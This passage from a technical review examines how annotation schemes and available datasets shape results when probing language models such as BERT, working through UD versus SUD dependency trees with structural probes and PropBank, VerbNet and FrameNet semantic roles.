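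The language counts only partly fit the explanation. Basque appears in more articles than Hindi, although Basque has fewer than a million speakers and Hindi has hundreds of millions. A Basque treebank was available early enough for Köhn to use in 2015, but Hindi and Arabic also have sizeable treebanks, so a treebank alone is not enough to attract researchers. Basque, Finnish and Turkish also have many case endings and differ greatly from English in structure, which makes them attractive for testing whether findings about English generalise.

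The popularity of agreement is harder to attribute to labelled data. Researchers can test agreement without a treebank, by writing pairs such as "the label on the bottles is torn" and "the label on the bottles are torn". Linguists care about such pairs because the verb has to agree with "label" and not with the nearer noun, which requires some grasp of sentence structure. This interest could make agreement popular even if nobody had annotated it. Coreference is also hard to explain by the supply of labelled data. It received little attention even though early probes of BERT had the labels they needed to recover it.

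Part-of-speech tagging is also easy to set up as a classification problem, as Graichen and colleagues mention. Binding is harder to set up this way because it involves a relation between two expressions, and the right answer may depend on the structure of the whole sentence. Even with equally good datasets for both, a researcher with limited time would probably choose parts of speech. López-Otal and colleagues similarly suggest that syntax may be popular because hierarchical structure is relatively easy to detect in the vectors.

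BERT's dominance has causes other than datasets. Graichen and colleagues attribute it to the model's early release, strong performance and suitability for many research questions. López-Otal and colleagues add that later models were often too large to examine with modest resources, or were closed, so outsiders could not obtain their representations. BERT's dominance also favoured English to some extent, because the original BERT is an English model.

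Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies on BERT-like models in 2022 and 11 in 2023, though treebanks were still available. They think criticism of the method, including Belinkov's, may have discouraged researchers, and interest was also shifting to models that predict the next word.

Existing datasets probably influence what people probe, especially when they want to cover many properties or languages at once. But the counts cannot separate this influence from others, because English parts of speech have plentiful labels but also a simple task, an early model and a large research community. Neither review records how much labelled data existed for each phenomenon when a study began. A better test would check whether probing studies of a property increased after a new dataset for it was released, compared with studies of similar properties that had no new data.

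A count of articles also cannot show what models encode. If few studies have probed for ellipsis, little is known from probes about whether models encode it. The count leaves out projects that researchers abandoned for lack of labels, which would matter most for judging how labelled data limit probing.

Graichen and colleagues recommend more work on neglected languages and on the border between syntax and meaning. They also want researchers to report complete results and agree on definitions, since only 42 of the 337 articles use a shared benchmark. Agreed definitions would make results easier to compare but would tie more studies to the same categories. The reviewers recognise this risk for languages other than English and warn against simply translating English test sets. They recommend the Spanish version of SyntaxGym, a set of grammar tests, which keeps the phenomena that Spanish shares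 with English and adds others, such as the subjunctive.

### Labels made with language models

Probing more phenomena requires new labels, which take a lot of work to make by hand. For Tigrinya, a Semitic language with nine to ten million speakers, Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl (2026), in *LLM Probe*, had to begin by scanning a dictionary and correcting the errors. Trained linguists then labelled 7,234 English–Tigrinya pairs for properties such as part of speech, gender and number. Two of them labelled 500 pairs independently, and their agreement was high, with kappas between 0.84 and 0.91. However, the average Tigrinya entry is only 1.37 words long, so the dataset is of little use for studying sentence structure. Teklehaymanot and colleagues used it to test models' answers rather than their representations.

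A language model can do the first round of labelling much faster. Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, used ChatGPT to label the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* for time, space, causality and character. They wrote a codebook that defined each category with examples, revised it several times and used it as the prompt. Anything that fitted no category was labelled "others". They then checked all 5,088 tokens (words or set phrases such as "in front of") in context and corrected the labels where necessary.

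A linear probe trained on the vectors from BERT's last layer, with extra weight given to mistakes on rare labels, labelled 94 per cent of the test tokens correctly. As a control, the same probe was trained on random vectors and scored 47 per cent.

The gap between the probe's 94 and the control's 47 exaggerates the result. "Others" makes up 70.1 per cent of the tokens, so the majority baseline is about 70. The control scored below that, presumably because the extra weight on rare labels made it predict them too often. It also used a random vector for each token, so it could not show whether the real probe had memorised words such as "he". A static embedding for each word would have been a more demanding control.

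The probe still did more than predict the most common label. It found 80 per cent of the time tokens and 66 per cent of the space tokens. It also found six of the eight causality tokens in the test set, though half of the tokens it labelled as causality were something else. The whole dataset has only 25 causality tokens, and 11 of them are the word "for". Bei and colleagues accept that the probe may have learned particular words instead of a general idea of causality.

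Bei and colleagues also identify a problem with the annotation scheme. About 60 per cent of the character tokens are pronouns and another 19 per cent are proper nouns, partly because the codebook defines the category in those terms. A probe that recognised only parts of speech could therefore score well. Bei and colleagues leave a baseline that uses parts of speech alone to future work. Without it, their results may largely reflect part of speech, the most heavily probed property.

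When Bei and colleagues clustered the vectors of the four narrative categories without using the labels, the clusters matched the categories hardly better than chance, with a score of 0.081 where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that BERT encodes the dimensions but not as separate clusters. The test is not very informative, because they asked for 12 clusters when there were four categories, and character alone accounted for 78 per cent of the tokens.

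Bei and colleagues, not ChatGPT, chose the categories, which they took from narrative theory. That theory also includes perspective, the narrator's relation to the story, but they left it out because it often stays the same for a whole chapter and so does not suit labels on single words. Their probe therefore cannot provide any information about perspective. They also decided what counted as a token and where each category ended, and the corrected labels still contain inconsistencies. For example, "for" is labelled "causality" in "what an establishment it would be for one of them" but "others" in "What a fine thing for our girls". Bei and colleagues give no figures for agreement between annotators.

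Checking a model's labels is also different from labelling independently. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to assign themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to excerpts from community discussions. Some workers saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama. These workers were no faster than the others but usually felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. The models scored higher when Schroeder and colleagues used those labels as the correct answers.

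The effect of seeing the model's answer first may be much smaller for Bei and colleagues, because they knew their own codebook well and whether "Mr. Bennet" is a character is hardly a matter of opinion. It could matter more for a word like "for". One precaution is to have annotators make their own judgement before they see the model's label, as they did for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what text reveals about its speaker. Comparing the two was still useful, because the model identified some cases that the annotators had missed.

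Researchers also need existing labels to test whether a language model is a competent annotator. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) used test sets for which the researchers already had reference annotations, often from their own work. Their prompt for one part-of-speech task included all of CLAWS, an established set of English word-class tags. If nobody has annotated a category before, researchers have to label a sample by hand before they can measure how well the model does.

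## One set of sentences under two dependency schemes

To find out how much a probe's result depends on its labels, a researcher has to keep the text, the language model and the probe the same and change only the annotation scheme. Kulmizev and colleagues did this in 2020 with two dependency schemes, UD and SUD. In most of the 13 languages, their probe recovered UD trees more accurately than SUD trees. However, the two schemes also produce trees of different shapes, and shape alone may account for much of the gap.

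### UD and SUD analyses of one sentence

In a dependency tree, every word in a sentence except the root depends on another word, called its head. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root. The tree's height is the depth of its deepest word.

UD and SUD differ in how they treat the auxiliary "has" and the preposition "from" in the sentence "The dog has chased the cat from the room".

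| Word | Head in UD | Depth in UD | Head in SUD | Depth in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | 2 | dog | 2 |
| dog | chased | 1 | has | 1 |
| has | chased | 1 | none (root) | 0 |
| chased | none (root) | 0 | has | 1 |
| the | cat | 2 | cat | 3 |
| cat | chased | 1 | chased | 2 |
| from | room | 2 | chased | 2 |
| the | room | 2 | room | 4 |
| room | chased | 1 | from | 3 |

UD puts the main verb at the top and attaches "dog", "has", "cat" and "room" directly to it. The other words attach to the nouns. SUD puts the auxiliary at the top, with the subject and the main verb below it, and puts the preposition above its noun. Only four of the nine words have the same head in both trees. The SUD tree is twice as tall, but its links are shorter on average. Its longest link, from "chased" to "from", spans three words, while UD's longest, from "chased" to "room", spans five.

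UD's designers wanted sentences with the same meaning to have similar trees in different languages. According to an early version of Universal Dependencies' *Syntax*, the project's page of general principles, content words vary less between languages than function words do, so making them heads maximises parallelism. For example, Swedish expresses "was chased" in a single word, "jagades". Under UD, the verb is the root in both languages, and the English tree has an extra word, "was", attached to it. Under SUD, the English root is "was", which has no counterpart in the Swedish tree. The current version of *Syntax* says that UD should have as much parallelism as possible "(but not more)", and that some of its links are convenient encodings that imply nothing about which word is really the head.

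Gerdes and colleagues objected that a scheme that minimizes the differences between languages is less useful for comparing their syntax. They also thought that UD's trees were too flat. In SUD, they chose heads by distribution, or where a phrase can occur. English speakers say "Mary slept" but not "To Mary slept", and "The boy talked to Mary" but not "The boy talked Mary". Since "Mary" and "to Mary" cannot replace each other, they reasoned that "Mary" does not determine where "to Mary" can occur, so the head must be "to". They could not test "to" directly because it never occurs without a noun or a verb. The same reasoning makes "has" the head of "has chosen".

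They did not follow the test everywhere. "Boy" and "the boy" also occur in different places, but SUD keeps the noun as the head, as UD does. The main reversals affect prepositions and postpositions, auxiliaries, forms of "be" that link a subject to a description, and markers such as "that" and the "to" of an infinitive. These words are common enough that the reversals change the trees of many sentences. In an example from Gerdes and colleagues, "I am out of the office today but will be back tomorrow" has a depth of three under UD and five under SUD.

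### How the structural probe recovers a tree

Kulmizev and colleagues used the structural probe from Hewitt and Manning's *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). The probe is based on the idea that a model might store a syntax tree as a set of distances between word vectors. Stanford NLP's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was", but the chef was out of food. If the model represents this structure, some transformation of its vectors should bring "chef" closer to "was" than "store" is.

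The transformation is the probe's matrix $B$, which training chooses to minimise the total error in the predicted distances:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s^\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,d_{T^\ell}(w_i,w_j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\,\right|$$

Here $d_{T^\ell}(w_i,w_j)$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the gold tree of sentence $\ell$, and $|s^\ell|$ is the length of the sentence. Dividing by the squared length stops long sentences, which contain many more word pairs, from dominating the result.

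For a new sentence, the probe computes the distance between every pair of words and then finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Hewitt and Manning recovered 82.5 per cent of the gold links in Penn Treebank sentences from layer 15 of BERT-large. Joining each word to the next one recovers 48.9 per cent, and a network with an untrained layer for handling context gave 59.8 per cent. Accuracy stopped improving once the matrix's output vectors reached 64 or 128 numbers.

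Distances do not indicate which of two linked words is the head. For this, Hewitt and Manning trained another matrix, $C$, to make the squared length of each transformed vector match the word's depth:

$$\min_C \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s^\ell|}\sum_{i}\left|\,\mathrm{depth}(w_i)-\lVert Ch_i\rVert^2\,\right|$$

They explain their focus on distance in a footnote, where they call decisions about the heads of prepositional phrases and auxiliaries "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest that distances allow the model's choices of head to differ from the annotators'. This is true if a scheme only reverses a link, because the distance between "from" and "room" is one in either direction. But SUD also moves links, such as the one between "chased" and "room", so the choice of head still affects the distances the probe has to fit.

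Hewitt and Manning's own gold trees followed Stanford Dependencies, an older scheme. The basic version of that scheme makes the preposition the head of its noun, as SUD does, but attaches auxiliaries to the main verb, as UD does. Their high scores therefore do not favour either UD or SUD.

Kulmizev and colleagues combined the two matrices to produce trees with heads. They allowed a link between two words only from the one with the smaller predicted depth to the other, and gave links with shorter predicted distances higher scores. The shallowest word became the root, and an algorithm then found the tree with the highest total score. Because links can only run from shallower to deeper words, every other word gets as its head the shallower word with the shortest predicted distance to it.

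For example, a probe might predict depths of 0.2 for "chased", 1.1 for "room" and 1.9 for "from", and distances of 1.2 between "chased" and "room", 0.8 between "room" and "from", and 2.1 between "chased" and "from". "Room" has to attach to "chased", the only shallower word. "From" could attach to either of the others, and "room" is nearer, so the result is the UD analysis. If the predicted depth of "from" were 1.0 and nothing else changed, "from" would have to attach to "chased", and "room" would attach to "from", which is the SUD analysis. One error in predicted depth can therefore give two words the wrong heads.

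### Results in 13 languages

Kulmizev and colleagues tested multilingual BERT and ELMo. Multilingual BERT has 12 layers, and Google trained it on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. ELMo is an older design with two recurrent layers, which process a sentence one word at a time in each direction. The researchers used a separate ELMo model for each language, trained on 20 million words.

The gold trees came from version 2.4 of the UD treebanks and from the SUD project's automatic conversions of them. The treebanks ranged from 3,664 sentences for Turkish to 48,814 for Russian. The researchers trained separate probes for each scheme on every layer and on a weighted average of all the layers, with learned weights. They measured unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words whose head the probe predicts correctly.

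On average across the languages, the probe scored higher with UD from layer 3 of BERT and from layer 2 of ELMo. UD's largest lead at any one BERT layer was 3 points, at layer 7, near where the probe was most accurate. In the weighted average of BERT's layers, UD led by 4 points. This lead was statistically significant, as was the corresponding lead for ELMo. UD led in both models even though ELMo's scores were lower throughout, with a maximum of 65 points compared with BERT's 79.

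The averages combine languages with very different results. In BERT's best layers, UD scored more than 10 points higher than SUD for Italian and Japanese, and it also had a clear advantage for Chinese, Hebrew and Hindi. For Russian, the scores were 71 for UD and 69 for SUD. For Basque, SUD tended to score higher, mostly in the first four and last two layers, with little difference in the layers where the probe worked best. Neither scheme had a clear advantage for Finnish or Korean.

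Kulmizev and colleagues make conflicting statements about Turkish. In the passage on treebank size, they give BERT scores of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD. Elsewhere they list Turkish among the languages that do not prefer UD and even call it "SUD-preferring", but they conclude that it has no clear preference. A nine-point lead for UD is hard to believe, because it would put Turkish close to Italian and Japanese, although its UD and SUD trees differ much less than theirs. "No clear preference" is the safest reading, and the 43 may be a misprint.

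### Treebank size and supervised parsers

Small treebanks give a probe less to learn from, so Kulmizev and colleagues repeated the experiment with every treebank cut down to 3,664 sentences. Some scores fell in the languages that had lost the most data, but the gap between UD and SUD barely changed. This is expected, since each language has the same number of sentences under both schemes.

A more serious possibility is that SUD trees are harder to predict. To test this, the researchers trained full parsers on both schemes. These parsers also start from multilingual BERT, but training adjusts BERT's parameters as well as those of a much more flexible classifier on top. Average UAS was 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD. When the type of each link also had to be correct, the averages were 86.5 for UD and 86.8 for SUD. Neither difference was statistically significant.

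Wisniewski and Lacroix (2025), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing*, obtained a compatible result with a different kind of parser. Converting particular constructions in the UD treebanks into more traditional analyses did not systematically improve the parser's accuracy.

Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that SUD is no harder to learn. That is true for a parser that can change BERT's vectors during training, but it may not be true for a linear probe, which cannot change them. The parsers' nearly equal scores are also roughly what we would expect from the equal-information argument, so the 4-point lead probably reflects ease of extraction.

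The probe's accuracy on different word classes gives some reason to think that UD's lead has a linguistic basis. With BERT, the probe was more accurate under UD for every word class except pronouns, and the advantage was greatest for function words. The advantage for prepositions is unsurprising, because UD attaches "from" to a noun that follows almost immediately, while under SUD the probe has to decide whether "from the room" goes with "chased" or with "cat". But under UD the probe has to make the same decision when it attaches "room". If the schemes only moved the difficult choice from one word to another, the probe should have been less accurate on nouns under UD, but it was more accurate on them too.

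### The effect of tree height

Across the 13 languages, the average height is 4.20 for UD trees and 5.91 for SUD trees. The increase from UD to SUD varies greatly, as do the probe results:

| Language | Prepositions and postpositions (% of words) | UD height | SUD height | Increase | Probe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25 | 4.40 | 8.18 | 3.78 | UD |
| Hindi | 22 | 4.25 | 7.41 | 3.16 | UD |
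| Chinese | 5 | 4.30 | 6.56 | 2.26 | UD |
| Hebrew | 14 | 5.07 | 7.30 | 2.23 | UD |
| Italian | 14 | 4.21 | 6.28 | 2.07 | UD |
| Finnish | 2 | 3.42 | 4.22 | 0.80 | No clear preference |
| Basque | 2 | 3.49 | 4.18 | 0.69 | Leans to SUD |
| Turkish | 3 | 3.01 | 3.37 | 0.36 | No clear preference |
| Korean | 2 | 3.86 | 4.07 | 0.21 | No clear preference |

Kulmizev and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the increase in height and UD's lead, so height statistically accounts for about two thirds (0.82² ≈ 0.67) of the variation in that lead between languages. They concluded that UD's lower trees could largely explain the preference. Chinese fits this explanation even though it has few prepositions, because its increase in height is still large and the preference for UD is clear.

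The increases are small for Finnish, Basque and Turkish because these languages often use word endings where English uses prepositions and auxiliaries. The small increase for Korean is partly due to the treebank, which does not always split function words from the content words they accompany. Annotators' decisions about where words end therefore helped determine whether the probe could show a preference.

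Geometry gives a reason to expect that linear probes will have trouble with tall trees. For the squared distance between every pair of words to equal the number of links between them exactly, each link needs its own direction, at right angles to all the others. A word's position relative to the root is then the sum of the directions on the path between them. In the example sentence, the position of the last "the" combines two directions under UD and four under SUD. A linear probe can find these directions only if the model's vector for "the" already contains something corresponding to each of them.

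More recent evidence also suggests that the probe is less accurate on deeper links. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on English UD trees, using vectors from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They also used a variant that predicts the direction and type of each link. Accuracy fell as the head of a link got deeper, and at a depth of ten the probes did no better than distances between the models' raw vectors, which involve no trained matrix. Accuracy also fell with linear distance, the number of words from one end of the link to the other. The words' predictability had little effect on accuracy.

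Deep links in ordinary text are often also long, so Diego-Simón and colleagues generated sentences that varied depth and distance separately. To vary depth, they nested clauses, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", and tested the innermost subject and verb, which are always adjacent. Accuracy still dropped as they added clauses. To vary distance, they put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

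In the comparison of UD with SUD, distance favours SUD and depth favours UD. UD links are slightly longer, averaging 3.14 words against 3.00, which should give SUD a small advantage. But the difference in tree height is much larger, and UD scored higher. Kulmizev and colleagues found no significant correlation between the differences in link length and in accuracy. They also found that SUD was slightly ahead for the root and the words directly below it but fell behind deeper in the tree. In sentences of up to ten words, the schemes scored the same. These results fit an explanation based on depth.

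This does not settle the matter, because Diego-Simón and colleagues studied only UD trees, in which a deep link usually lies inside several phrases or clauses. A SUD link can be deep just because an auxiliary and a preposition stand above it, and such links might be easier for the probe to recover. The correlation is also hard to interpret, because SUD trees become taller by reversing links to function words, so the languages with the largest increase in height are those in which the two schemes disagree most often. The same languages would show the largest lead for UD if BERT's vectors favoured links between content words. Korean could hardly show a preference either way, because its trees are nearly the same under both schemes.

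One way to separate the explanations would be to make UD trees taller without changing the analysis of prepositions or auxiliaries. Some linguists treat "the" as the head of "the room", an analysis that Gerdes and colleagues considered but left out of SUD. A program could apply it to a UD treebank by reversing the links between determiners and nouns. If accuracy then fell by about as much as expected from the extra height, tree shape would be the likelier cause.

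Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, offer another way to examine the differences. They scored the structural probe separately on 42 types of link in Penn Treebank sentences annotated with Stanford Dependencies. Besides the distance between the words, they considered how varied the heads of each type of link are. Their measure is

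$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of links with head $x$, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. It is ordinary entropy adjusted so that similar heads add less variety. Together with the average and spread of the logarithm of distance, it accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy between types of link in BERT. Greater distance and more varied heads both went with lower accuracy. The pattern was similar in DeBERTa, ModernBERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J.

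By this measure, SUD should have an advantage for many nouns. For example, it attaches "room" to "from", one of a small set of prepositions, while UD attaches it to "chased", one of thousands of verbs. Neither the variety of heads nor the length of links seems to explain why UD did better, so depth is the strongest known alternative explanation to a real preference for content words.

### More recent models and other grammars

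Nobody appears to have repeated the UD–SUD comparison on a language model from 2025 or 2026. Recent studies mostly use one scheme and address other questions about the trees. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) examined the order in which BERT's layers build up a sentence. They found that small phrases such as "a major stir" become recoverable in lower layers and the main structure of the clause in higher ones. Their gold trees came from an automatic parser, and they defined the main structure as the root verb with its direct dependents. Which words this includes depends on the scheme. In the sentence about the dog, the root's direct dependents are "dog", "has", "cat" and "room" under UD, but only "dog" and "chased" under SUD. Comparing layers under both schemes would show whether BERT's apparent order of construction also depends on the scheme.

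Chen and Chin used UD-trained probes on their 13 recent models to look for a distinction that UD distances are supposed to lack. They compared questions such as these:

- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

They measured the probe's distance between the last subject and its verb, which they took to be one link apart in all three. Compared with "him eat", the distance was greater for "him to eat" and smaller for "he ate". This held in most layers of all 13 models, though the differences were only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a baseline of 2 to 3. The extra word "to" might explain the greater distance, but it can't explain the difference between "he ate" and "him eat", which are both pairs of adjacent words.

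Chen and Chin suggest an explanation from Chomsky's phase theory, in which speakers build sentences in stages and each completed stage forms a unit. On this account, "he" and "ate" belong to a completed clause and so end up closer together. To test this, they replaced the model's vector for the main verb with one from another kind of question, such as the vector for "expect" with that for "think", and left the words unchanged. In eight of the 13 models, all the measured distances moved in the predicted directions.

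If they are right, a probe trained on UD can reveal more than UD's distances contain. This is possible because the structural probe outputs a continuous number, which can vary between word pairs with the same gold distance. As with the number words, the researchers still had to think of the distinction and choose sentences that would expose it.

Chen and Chin do not fully exclude a simpler explanation. Some grammars treat "him" in "expect him to eat" as the object of "expect", which puts "him" and "eat" two links apart. Chen and Chin mention this analysis, but reply that it matters only whether the distance is the same in all three questions. They checked this with an automatic parser that follows a Stanford-style scheme, but the probe learned its distances from a UD treebank. If the treebank's annotators also used the object analysis for "see him eat", the probe would have learned to put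 "him" and "eat" further apart than "he" and "ate". The shorter distance for "he ate" would then come from UD, and "to" could account for the rest. Replacing the main verb's vector might not rule this out, because "think", unlike "expect", does not take "him" as an object. Looking at how the treebank annotates such sentences would be a better check.

UD and SUD can be compared using the same probe and the same score because both give every word a single head. Comparisons with other kinds of grammar are harder to interpret. Li points out that conclusions about a model's syntax may depend on the formalism, and dependencies are only one of many. Researchers have also probed for phrase structure and for the tags of categorial grammar, which specify how each word can combine with its neighbours. But scores for brackets or tags are not on the same scale as scores for heads, so a higher score for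 one grammar would not show that the model's representations fit it better. It also would not show which grammar the model relies on, since *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* found a mismatch between probe scores and results on grammar tests.

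## One set of sentences under several semantic-role schemes

Semantic-role schemes are easier to compare than brackets and dependency heads because the probe's task can stay the same under each scheme. A semantic role is the part a participant plays in an event. John is the giver and Mary is the recipient in both "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John", even though the subject changes. Linguists have never agreed on how many roles there are, so several projects have labelled them differently, sometimes in the same sentences. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) gave a probe the same verbs and participants under three of these schemes and changed only the labels.

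### What each scheme merges and separates

Kuznetsov (2021) compares the three schemes on the sentence "Mary bought a car" in *The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design*, a doctoral thesis that extends the study.

| Scheme | Entry for "bought" | Mary | a car | Other words under the same entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | buy.01 | Arg0 | Arg1 | None |
| VerbNet | get-13.5.1 | Agent | Theme | "attain", "book", "hire", "order" |
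| FrameNet | Commerce_buy | Buyer | Goods | "purchase", "purchaser", "client" |

PropBank adds roles to the sentences of the Penn Treebank. Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury (2005), in *The Proposition Bank*, found it too difficult to define one set of roles for all verbs, so they numbered each verb's roles separately. Arg0 is generally the participant most like a typical agent, and Arg1 the one most like a typical patient, which undergoes the event. The higher numbers have no consistent meaning across verbs. Arg2 is the instrument for "kick", the recipient for "offer" and the distance moved for "edge", as in "revenue edged up 3.4%". A probe trained on these labels therefore has no separate output for recipients.

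VerbNet groups verbs into classes by the sentence patterns they fit and uses about 30 named roles with general definitions. It labels the subject of "I saw a cat" an Experiencer and the subject of "Mary bought a car" an Agent, while PropBank labels both Arg0. FrameNet groups words by the kind of situation they describe, called a frame, and gives each frame its own roles. Its label "Buyer" separates buyers from all other agents but does not show that buyers and people who break windows are both agents.

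The linguist David Dowty argued in 1991 that no list of roles would be satisfactory. The roles in a short list have blurred boundaries, and sharpening those boundaries requires more and more roles. He proposed describing each participant by properties instead, some typical of agents and others of patients. Buyers and sellers, for example, have very similar agent-like properties, which would explain why English has both "buy", with the buyer as subject, and "sell", with the seller as subject.

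*Semantic Proto-Roles* (Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues, 2015) turned Dowty's properties into questions such as "How likely or unlikely is it that the participant chose to be involved?", answered on a scale from 1 to 5. In "She saw a cat", "she" gets 5 for being sentient and for being aware of the event, 2 for choosing to be involved, and 1 for being destroyed. She gets 3 for changing location, where 3 means "not enough information". A single trusted annotator rated 11 properties for the participants of about 5,000 verbs in PropBank sentences. The ratings formed far more combinations than any existing scheme has roles. Other researchers have looked for finer role groupings in a model's representations without using role labels.

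The three categorical schemes largely overlap once the verb is known. The Arg0 of "buy" is an Agent in VerbNet and a Buyer in FrameNet, while the Arg0 of "see" is an Experiencer in VerbNet, so "Arg0" alone does not determine the VerbNet or FrameNet label. Much of what these two schemes add to PropBank is therefore information about the verb. If the choice of scheme affects a probe, it should mainly affect how the probe uses the verb's vector.

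### Layer weights and anchor tasks

Kuznetsov and Gurevych froze multilingual BERT and trained a linear probe on pairs of words. This follows edge probing, a set of tasks in which a classifier labels a word or phrase, or the relation between two of them. The probe receives one vector for the verb (the predicate) and one for the participant (the argument), but not the verb's gold sense. Because the probe is linear, each vector contributes separately to a label's score. For example, the vector for "bought" can raise the scores of Buyer, Seller and Goods, and the vector for "Mary" can raise the scores of roles that usually belong to subjects, so that Buyer gets the highest score.

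Instead of probing each layer separately, this probe mixes all the layers and learns how much of each to use. For word $i$ with vector $e_i^l$ at layer $l$, the probe's input is

$$\bar{e}_i = \gamma \sum_{l=0}^{m} w_l\, e_i^l, \qquad w_l = \frac{\exp(a_l)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k)}.$$

Training adjusts the numbers $a_l$ and the overall scale $\gamma$ together with the classifier. The weights $w_l$ are positive and sum to 1. The technique comes from ELMo, and *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) used it to estimate which layers of BERT matter for each linguistic task. That study summarised the weights by their centre of gravity, $\sum_l l\,w_l$, which is the average layer the probe uses.

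Kuznetsov and Gurevych made two changes. They learned separate layer weights for predicates and arguments, since a probe may need different information about each. They also compared the weights for each role scheme with those for simpler "anchor" tasks on single words and pairs of words. These tasks include identifying a word, its dictionary form, its part of speech, or its dependency relation to another word. If the role probe and the dependency probe weight the layers similarly, they probably use similar information.

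The centre of gravity is too crude for this comparison. A probe that relies entirely on layer 5 has the same centre as one that divides its weight equally between layers 2 and 8. Kuznetsov and Gurevych therefore used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of weights $p$ and $q$ layer by layer:

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_l p_l \log \frac{p_l}{q_l}.$$

It is zero if the weights are identical and grows as they diverge.

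### Data and accuracy

The English sentences come from the Penn Treebank and already had PropBank labels. Kuznetsov and Gurevych added VerbNet and FrameNet labels through SemLink, a project that maps PropBank's roles to those of the other two schemes. They kept a verb only if all its roles had unambiguous counterparts in both, which may have removed some of the cases where the schemes disagree most. This left 23,900 arguments in 11,300 sentences. The German data, from Heidelberg University's *SR3de*, have 5,500 arguments in 2,800 sentences and also carry all three kinds of label.

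| | Number of labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English PropBank | 5 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| English VerbNet | 23 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| English FrameNet | 189 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| German PropBank | 10 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| German VerbNet | 29 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| German FrameNet | 300 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

These are the best scores on the development data over 20 rounds of training, so they may be slightly optimistic. PropBank has the highest accuracy in English, but it has only five labels, and a probe on an untrained copy of BERT is already right two thirds of the time. Replacing the untrained copy with the trained model removes almost the same share of the probe's errors under each scheme in English: 88 per cent for PropBank, 89 for VerbNet and 90 for FrameNet. The accuracies therefore give no good reason to think that BERT favours one of the schemes, and Kuznetsov and Gurevych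 treat them as secondary to the layer weights.

### The scheme changes the layers used for the verb

The centres of gravity below show the main result, along with three of the anchor tasks.

| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor: identity of the word | 4.80 | 5.20 |
| Anchor: dictionary form and part of speech | 4.99 | 5.09 |
| Anchor: dependency relation (head word) | 5.36 | 6.01 |
| PropBank predicate | 5.47 | 5.18 |
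| VerbNet predicate | 4.28 | 5.24 |
| FrameNet predicate | 4.36 | 5.13 |
| PropBank argument | 6.11 | 6.12 |
| VerbNet argument | 6.05 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet argument | 6.16 | 5.75 |

For English arguments, the scheme makes hardly any difference. All three probes draw on layers similar to the dependency probe's. This makes sense, because whether "Mary" is the subject of "bought" is useful evidence under any of the schemes.

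For English predicates, the centre is more than a layer lower under VerbNet and FrameNet than under PropBank. In the comparison with the anchor tasks, PropBank's weights for the verb resemble those of the dependency and part-of-speech probes, while VerbNet's and FrameNet's resemble those of the probes that identify words. A researcher who had used only PropBank would have concluded that BERT stores information about roles alongside syntactic information, but with FrameNet would have placed part of it lower down, with information about individual words.

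Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the difference to how the schemes assign roles. Under VerbNet and FrameNet, the probe needs information about which group the verb belongs to before it can assign a label. Under PropBank, almost any verb can have an Arg0, so other information, such as whether the verb is passive, may be more useful.

The evidence does not fully support Kuznetsov and Gurevych's inference that BERT's lower layers also encode the sense of the verb. The most similar anchor tasks require identifying the word, not its intended sense, and a probe can often succeed without information about the sense. According to Palmer and colleagues, only 21.6 per cent of the verbs in PropBank have more than one entry. These are probably the more common verbs, so sense must matter in a fair number of sentences, but testing this would require analysing those sentences separately. The centres of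 4.28 and 4.36 also do not support Kuznetsov and Gurevych's suggestion that VerbNet draws on deeper, more syntactic layers than FrameNet does.

### The German labels called PropBank

The German results did not fit the pattern. PropBank's centre for predicates was 5.18, almost the same as VerbNet's and FrameNet's, and well below the 6.01 for dependency relations. Kuznetsov and Gurevych thought word order and case endings were unlikely causes, since the other tasks showed no comparable difference between the languages. They looked instead at the labels, where the German data had ten numbered roles, although PropBank's run only from Arg0 to Arg5.

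The explanation lies in the history of the corpus. Zhang and Pado (2009), in *German corpus for the CoNLL-2009 shared task*, state that the data derive from the TIGER treebank and SALSA, a corpus annotated with FrameNet-style frames. A partly automatic conversion had turned SALSA's named roles into numbers, apparently one frame at a time. Kuznetsov's thesis gives examples, which in English would be:

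- "The speaker welcomed the decision."
- "The employees criticised that ..."
- "The minister regretted the cancellation."
- "He defended the proposal."

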